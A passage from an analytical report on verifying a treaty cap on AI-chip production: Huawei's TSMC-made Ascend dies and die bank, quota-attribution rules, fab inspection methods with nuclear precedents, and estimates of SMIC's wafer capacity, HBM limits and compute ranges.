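An inspector can't tell from the names Ascend 910B and 910C which foundry made the dies inside. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, before the years the House committee gives for Sophgo's orders, so the earliest presumably contained SMIC dies. But Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. They don't say how many chips this covers or whether the sample was random, so SMIC could still have made a substantial share of the dies.

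Confusing the two foundries would hardly matter here for a node-weighted cap, because SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 would have almost the same weight. It would matter more for a product made on both N+2 and TSMC's much denser N5. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has obtained a data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, from TSMC's 5 nm process despite the controls. They also mention a rumour that another intermediary still supplies Huawei with TSMC wafers, but they could not verify it.

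A count at TSMC would have measured the right area but attributed it to Sophgo. Since Sophgo is also Chinese, China's total would still have been correct, but Huawei's would have been 1.9 billion mm² too low. This error would matter under a treaty with a quota for each company.

An order from a front company in a third country would also make the national totals wrong. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that chips could reach China this way, through countries such as Singapore or Malaysia.

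Inspectors could have exposed the diversion by checking Sophgo's stock against TSMC's shipments. Sophgo would have had to show them 2.9 million dies, whether in finished chips, in storage or as scrap. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the material one plant reports shipping with what another reports receiving. The method requires access to the customer as well as the factory.

### The die bank

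TSMC says it stopped making the dies in October 2024, but Huawei kept packaging the ones it had. Patel and colleagues call this stock a die bank and say it sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected it to run out by about June 2026. A die that TSMC made in 2023 could therefore have first entered service in 2026.

They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. At Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%, these would have needed between 630,000 and 950,000 dies, depending on how many of the chips were 910Cs. Even if every die came from TSMC, Huawei would have had roughly 1.9 to 2.3 million left in stock at the start of 2025, assuming it used none in 2023.

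An annual production cap starting on 1 January 2025 would not have covered that stock of 1.3 to 1.5 billion mm², which is about as much silicon as Huawei's expected output for 2026 contains. Huawei could have stayed within a low limit on new silicon for a year while continuing to deliver AI chips.

Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which would need another 1.8 million dies. The dies from TSMC could have covered both years with 130,000 to 440,000 left over, plus one more for each die that SMIC supplied.

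Memory shortages can make die banks larger. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei could finish with the HBM it had. A stock of SMIC-made dies may therefore have built up alongside the TSMC-made dies.

A die bank would be hard to find in a search. Wafers are a little under 0.8 mm thick, so all 2.9 million dies would fill only about 1.5 cubic metres, not counting their trays. A treaty would have to make each state declare its unpackaged dies when it joined, and inspectors could compare the declaration with foundries' past shipments. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to register chips in clusters, which would not cover dies in a warehouse.

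### Which state's quota the dies should use

A treaty could count foreign-made dies against the state that manufactures them, the state that designs them or the state that finally uses them. The table applies each rule to the Sophgo dies. Under the last rule, it assumes that 80% of the dies end up in working chips.

| State charged | Whose quota | Years charged | Area charged (billion mm²) | Effect of naming Sophgo as the customer |
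| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | Taiwan's | 2023–2024 | 1.93 | None |
| Design | China's | 2023–2024 | 1.93 | Wrong company, right country |
| Final use | China's, if the chips run there | 2024–2026 | 1.54 | None, if inspectors find the chips |

Counting chips against the quota of the state where they are made is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors need only the factory's total output, which doesn't change if a customer lies about its identity. But under this rule China would have received 1.93 billion mm² of TSMC-made dies without using any of its quota, and could still have made its full allowance at SMIC. Taiwan's quota would also have to cover most of Nvidia's chips, so it would largely determine the world's supply. China, which claims Taiwan, might not accept a separate Taiwanese quota.

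If die area counted against the country where a chip was designed, Nvidia's chips would count as American and these dies as Chinese. If each country were allowed one billion mm² a year from the start of 2023, the Sophgo dies would have used 96% of China's allowance for 2023 and 2024, leaving almost nothing for chips made by SMIC.

A design rule works only if the foundry knows who the designer really is. A treaty could look at where the designer's ultimate parent company is based, as the US rule of November 2026 does. That would catch foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but not a front company that hides its connection to the real buyer. A design rule also ignores exports, so the H200s that Nvidia sells to China would count against the United States.

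Counting dies against the state of final use comes closest to measuring who has the compute. It would count those H200s against China, along with the Ascends. Under the same cap of one billion mm² a year, Huawei's shipments would have used 340 to 510 million mm² in 2024 and about 970 million in 2025, if all the chips ran in China. Nvidia's sales to China would have added to both totals and could have pushed China over its limit. But the dies still in Huawei's stock would not have counted, because this method counts dies only once they are in service.

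Final use is also the hardest of the three to verify, because inspectors have to find chips after they leave the factory. Even then, a data centre's location may not show who uses it, since a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad. A treaty could instead use the location of the customers' headquarters, as the November rule does according to Morrison Foerster, but inspectors would then need customer records from cloud companies as well as a count of chips.

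All parties would need to use the same rule for counting dies. If Taiwan counted them by where they were finally used and China counted them by where they were made, the Sophgo dies would appear in neither total. If the two swapped rules, the dies would appear in both.

A combination could avoid the worst gaps. The treaty could count dies toward the buyer's state when they leave the foundry, then move them to another state's total whenever the dies or finished chips cross a border. All 1.93 billion mm² would have counted toward China's total as TSMC shipped the dies, including those that later sat in the die bank. H200s exported to China would move to its total on delivery. Both governments would have to confirm each transfer, and a front company in a third country could still keep dies in the wrong state's total until someone found them.

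The treaty would then need a rule for dies that are discovered late. Under a cap of one billion mm² a year, deducting the Sophgo dies from China's future quota would cancel almost two years of production. China could object that it was being punished for a private company's fraud. But without a deduction, Huawei would keep the extra compute, and other companies would have a reason to try the same thing.

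## What fab monitoring can verify

Inspectors inside a fab could count its wafer starts almost exactly, but that count would put only loose bounds on compute. If SMIC started 540,000 advanced wafers in a year, the AI chips made from them could provide as much compute as anywhere from 200,000 to 3.5 million H100s. Most of that range comes from not knowing how many of the wafers carry AI dies, which inspectors could find out by examining patterned wafers. Undeclared fabs are a harder problem. Nuclear inspectors have mostly learned of undeclared sites through tips from intelligence agencies.

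### What an observer can establish

| Question | Main evidence | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a fab exist? | Satellite images, electricity use, equipment orders | Which process it runs |
| How many wafers could it process? | Number and type of lithography machines | How many it does process |
| How many wafers does it start? | Production records, cameras, purchases of blank wafers and chemicals | What is on the wafers |
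| How many wafers carry AI dies? | Masks, patterned wafers | How many dies work, and how fast they run |
| Where do the dies go? | Shipping records, counts at packaging plants | Dies in storage, or resold by a front company |

A large fab is hard to hide because it needs a very big building and a lot of electricity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests watching industrial development for new AI chip fabs, an idea it credits to Wasil and colleagues (2024). It also suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down.

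It is harder to tell from outside which process a fab runs. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so monitors could use its sales records to estimate the most a country could make on processes that need them, such as TSMC's N5. But SMIC makes its 7 nm chips without EUV. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML's older NXT:1980 machine can make 7 nm logic, and ASML can legally ship it to China, even to certain SMIC facilities. The same machine can also make much less advanced chips.

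The buyer's stated purpose is also weak evidence. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought the kinds of equipment SMIC needed by telling American suppliers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm.

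An inspector who has counted the lithography machines can estimate capacity:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ exposures per wafer

A lithography machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes 144,000 exposures in a 30-day month. That supports 3,600 wafers a month if each wafer needs 40 exposures on this type of machine, but only 2,400 if each needs 60. SMIC's reliance on repeated patterning therefore makes its capacity hard to estimate from equipment alone.

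Wafer starts are much easier to count from inside a fab than from outside. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes that usually hold 25, and their software logs each box at every machine. A fab that starts 45,000 wafers a month takes in about 60 boxes a day, which a camera at the entrance could record. Purchases of blank wafers are a rougher check, because fabs also buy wafers for tests and trial runs, and factories making memory or older chips use the same blanks.

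Slow production helps inspectors. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, about 135,000 wafers are in progress at any time, in 5,400 boxes. A manager could alter records overnight but would struggle to remove that many boxes before a surprise visit.

Inspectors would have to look at the masks or the printed patterns to find out which chips are on the wafers. Each Ascend 910C die is almost five times as large as Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, so the two are easy to tell apart. Designers could make AI dies smaller, though, and phone chips also have AI circuits, so inspectors might need to see the layout of each die. Foundries' customers would probably resist that, since their layouts are trade secrets.

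Once dies leave the fab, inspectors would need to compare shipments with stocks. This check could have exposed Sophgo, but here it would also have to cover the packaging plants.

### What the proposals would have inspectors count

The most detailed proposal is Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would track every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. If they couldn't monitor a plant adequately, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

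Article VI also covers chipmaking equipment. Countries in the treaty could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling this equipment would need the consent of every member of the treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many years.

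The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. It acknowledges that a chip's function is hard to recognise from the outside. Its fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, would not remove this problem, because inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were not making AI chips.

One of their precedents is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile and, in some cases, x-ray it. Gate monitoring would be much harder at a fab. A box of 25 wafers fits in the back of a car, so inspectors would have to check every box, not just large vehicles. At the earlier figure of 41 H100s per wafer, one box carries the dies for about 1,000 H100s.

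Most of this monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which might not be able to sign the treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC.

Other proposals count different things:

| Proposal | What inspectors would count or check |
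| --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | New AI chips, from fabrication of logic and HBM to installation |
| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Chips made, up to a maximum, or whether the fab makes only authorised designs |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips, starting from the fab or from a declared stock |
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Advanced AI chips by serial number and location, and the machines that make them |

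A check on authorised designs would suit a silicon cap better than it would suit a limit on the number of chips. Once inspectors have approved a design, they know its die area and can multiply that by the dies per wafer and the number of wafers to get the total die area. They would still have to confirm that the fab uses the approved masks.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which they think could verify claims about chip production. Many employees at a fab know roughly what it makes, so a state would struggle to keep a large false account consistent.

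Inspectors would need wafer records to check any of these chip counts, since a fab could otherwise leave whole batches out of its declaration.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker of Stanford University, finds that no state is known to have tried to divert a militarily significant amount of material from a facility under standard IAEA inspections. But the early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

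The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it special powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main source of the discovery.

Fabs are probably easier to find than small nuclear facilities, since they are large and depend on a few equipment makers. Analysts already know the names and locations of several Huawei-linked fabs. It is harder to establish what a known fab produces, and inspectors need the right to enter it to do so. Under standard nuclear agreements, the IAEA can request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it rarely does because governments expect strong evidence first. A chip treaty could avoid the need for such evidence by requiring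 routine visits to every fab with suitable lithography machines, including those whose operators claim to make only older chips.

The IAEA has also found inconsistencies in states' accounts by asking for documents. Syria said it had bought some material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed it for acid filtration. Inspectors could similarly compare a fab's declared process with its purchases, since a 28 nm line would have little need for the masks and materials used to make 7 nm chips.

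Standard nuclear inspections also don't cover uranium mines and mills, so inspectors can't work out a country's total uranium and check that declared facilities account for all of it. A chip treaty that ignored suppliers of blank wafers would have the same weakness. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added continuous monitoring of mines, mills and the places where Iran made centrifuges. The closest equivalent for chips would be to monitor wafer suppliers and makers of lithography machines.

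Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that can expand later, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For chips, this could mean starting with the few TSMC plants that make AI dies and SMIC's advanced lines.

### How many advanced wafers China starts

Estimates of China's current capacity show how little outsiders can establish without inspections. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The CSIS sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

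Later estimates are much lower. In February 2026, TrendForce relayed a Nikkei figure of fewer than 20,000 for the whole country. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for all Chinese processes at 28 nm and below. If that is right, SMIC's 7 nm lines alone could have a capacity of 45,000 only if the rest of the country makes almost nothing in that range.

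| Source of the estimate | Date | What it covers | Wafers per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS sources | End of 2025 (target) | SMIC, 7 nm | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | End of 2025 (forecast) | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 (forecast) | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 60,000 |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000 |
| UBS | Early 2026 | All of China, 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 |

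No public figure for 2026 appears to be an actual count. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, but its capacity before the increase is as uncertain as its capacity after. SMIC's own reports don't resolve this uncertainty. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, gives its utilisation as 93.7% in the second quarter, but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older types of chip.

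Revenue is only a weak check on wafer counts. SMIC's third-quarter revenue was $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At $10,000 a wafer, roughly what TSMC charges for 7 nm, 60,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or 56% of that revenue, while 20,000 would bring in 19%. The higher share seems large for a company with so many older lines, but it isn't impossible, and SMIC's actual price is unknown.

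*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. This fits the lower estimates better, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity.

### More fabs to watch

Inspectors would also have to look beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner warn that SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong could turn one choke point into a network of factories. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even 3,000 a month would be enough for about 330,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, assuming a 30% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, so missing one small production line could cause a large error.

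Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and that it works through a growing number of shell companies. They cite reporting that these fabs could together exceed SMIC's production in 2026. That does not seem to have happened. In February 2026, TrendForce described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

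China's plans would give inspectors much more work. Some of Nikkei's sources say Beijing hopes to add 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, on top of its nearer-term target of 100,000.

### Phone chips on the same lines

SMIC makes phone chips and AI chips on the same processes, so a count of advanced wafers doesn't show how many are for AI. Patel and colleagues say Ascend dies get a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity, because smaller phone dies yield better and make more commercial sense.

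Another way to estimate the share is to divide the number of wafers Huawei's AI chips need by total capacity. With an 80% packaging yield and a 30% die yield, the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 need about 3,900 wafers a month if none of their dies come from TSMC. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 3,500 a month at a 47% die yield or 5,500 at 30%. The total is 7,400 to 9,400 wafers a month, which would be 12 to 16% of a capacity of 60,000, or 37 to 47% of 20,000.

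Huawei's phone chips probably use a similar number of wafers. Epoch AI says Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. If Huawei makes 30 million phone chips a year, each about 140 mm², and 70% of the dies work, it needs about 8,500 wafers a month. Its AI and phone chips would then fit within 20,000 wafers a month, although SMIC also supplies other AI chip designers. The products on sale therefore don't require a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, but SMIC could still have that much, since it could have stored dies, had lower yields or served other customers.

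SMIC's financial reports show almost nothing about AI's share of its business. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) divides the company's revenue into 44% from consumer electronics, 17% from smartphones, 17% from industry and cars, 16% from computers and tablets, and 7% from connected devices and wearables, with no category for AI chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, reported strong demand for "AI-related" chips, but Ma's examples are power-management (BCD) chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which does the main AI calculations.

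The split between phone and AI chips could also change quickly. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC. Under a cap on all advanced wafers, China could move 8,500 wafers a month from phones to AI and roughly double its output of AI dies without starting any more wafers. Inspectors would have to look at the chip designs to detect the change.

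### Dies without memory

Even an exact count of AI dies can overstate compute if there isn't enough memory to turn them into finished chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that China would have enough advanced logic capacity for over five million 910Cs in 2026. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips.

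The logic figure was itself optimistic. At the yields used above, five million 910Cs would take about 46,000 wafers a month, or three quarters of SMIC's forecast capacity. In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend got at most 20,000 wafers a month. Making five million 910Cs at that rate would require 69% of the dies to work.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans, but it is the middle estimate from a model, not a count. The table shows where the memory comes from.

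| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The logic forecast of five million 910Cs would equal about 3.9 million H100s on paper, 4.5 times the estimate. The memory forecast of 300,000 910Cs would equal about 240,000 H100s, less than a third of the estimate. The forecast for Chinese HBM alone looks more accurate, with 240,000 chips against 250,000 to 300,000, but this is partly luck because a 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, half as many as a 910C.

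Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and their forecast for 2026 assumed no smuggling. They had also considered ordinary memory unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. Huawei found a use for it by designing the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

Huawei's 950PR, expected to make up half of the company's output in 2026, is a problem for any treaty that identifies AI chips by their HBM, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Epoch AI concludes that the chip's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the type common in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. But TrendForce, citing a Chinese news site, describes the 950's memory as HBM developed by Huawei. A treaty would need to define HBM by bandwidth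 or structure, because the maker's name for the memory could mislead inspectors.

Monitoring HBM production would still be useful as a second count. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If inspectors found far more new AI dies than the available HBM could supply, they would know to look for a stock of unpackaged dies or an undeclared source of memory.

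### From a wafer count to compute

Suppose inspectors have established that SMIC started exactly 45,000 advanced wafers a month, or 540,000 in a year, but know nothing else. The compute those wafers could provide depends on three uncertain quantities:

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of wafers with AI dies | 10% | 50% | 5 | Patel and colleagues' range of scenarios, rounded |
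| Die yield | 20% | 47% | 2.4 | Published yields, and the estimate for the Ascend 950's smaller dies |
| 16-bit TFLOPS per mm² | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.5 | DeepSeek's view of the 910C, and the fastest Ascend 950 |

Each wafer holds about 50,000 mm² of whole AI dies. With an 80% packaging yield, the low case is:

540,000 × 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.45 ≈ 194 million TFLOPS

That equals about 200,000 H100s. The high case gives 3.5 million, almost 18 times as many. Both estimates assume that SMIC's customers have enough memory for every good die.

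The three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, the usual method for combining errors (adding their squares, here on a logarithmic scale) narrows the range to 325,000 to 2.1 million H100s, a factor of 6.5. But yield and AI share probably rise together, since low yields are one reason SMIC gives little capacity to Ascend dies. If those two were perfectly correlated, the factor would be about 12.

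The AI share accounts for roughly three quarters of the combined uncertainty when the quantities are independent. Inspecting the patterns on the wafers would therefore reduce that uncertainty far more than a better estimate of yield or chip speed. The next table shows how the full range shrinks if inspectors find that 20% of the wafers carry AI dies and then that 30% of those dies work.

| What inspectors know | Compute (H100-equivalents) | High ÷ low |
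| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer starts | 200,000–3.5 million | 18 |
| Wafer starts and AI share | 390,000–1.4 million | 3.6 |
| Wafer starts, AI share and yield | 590,000–890,000 | 1.5 |

Observers without access to the fab don't know the wafer count either. The forecast of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026 is at least three times Nikkei's figure. That difference would widen the full range from a factor of 18 to more than 50.
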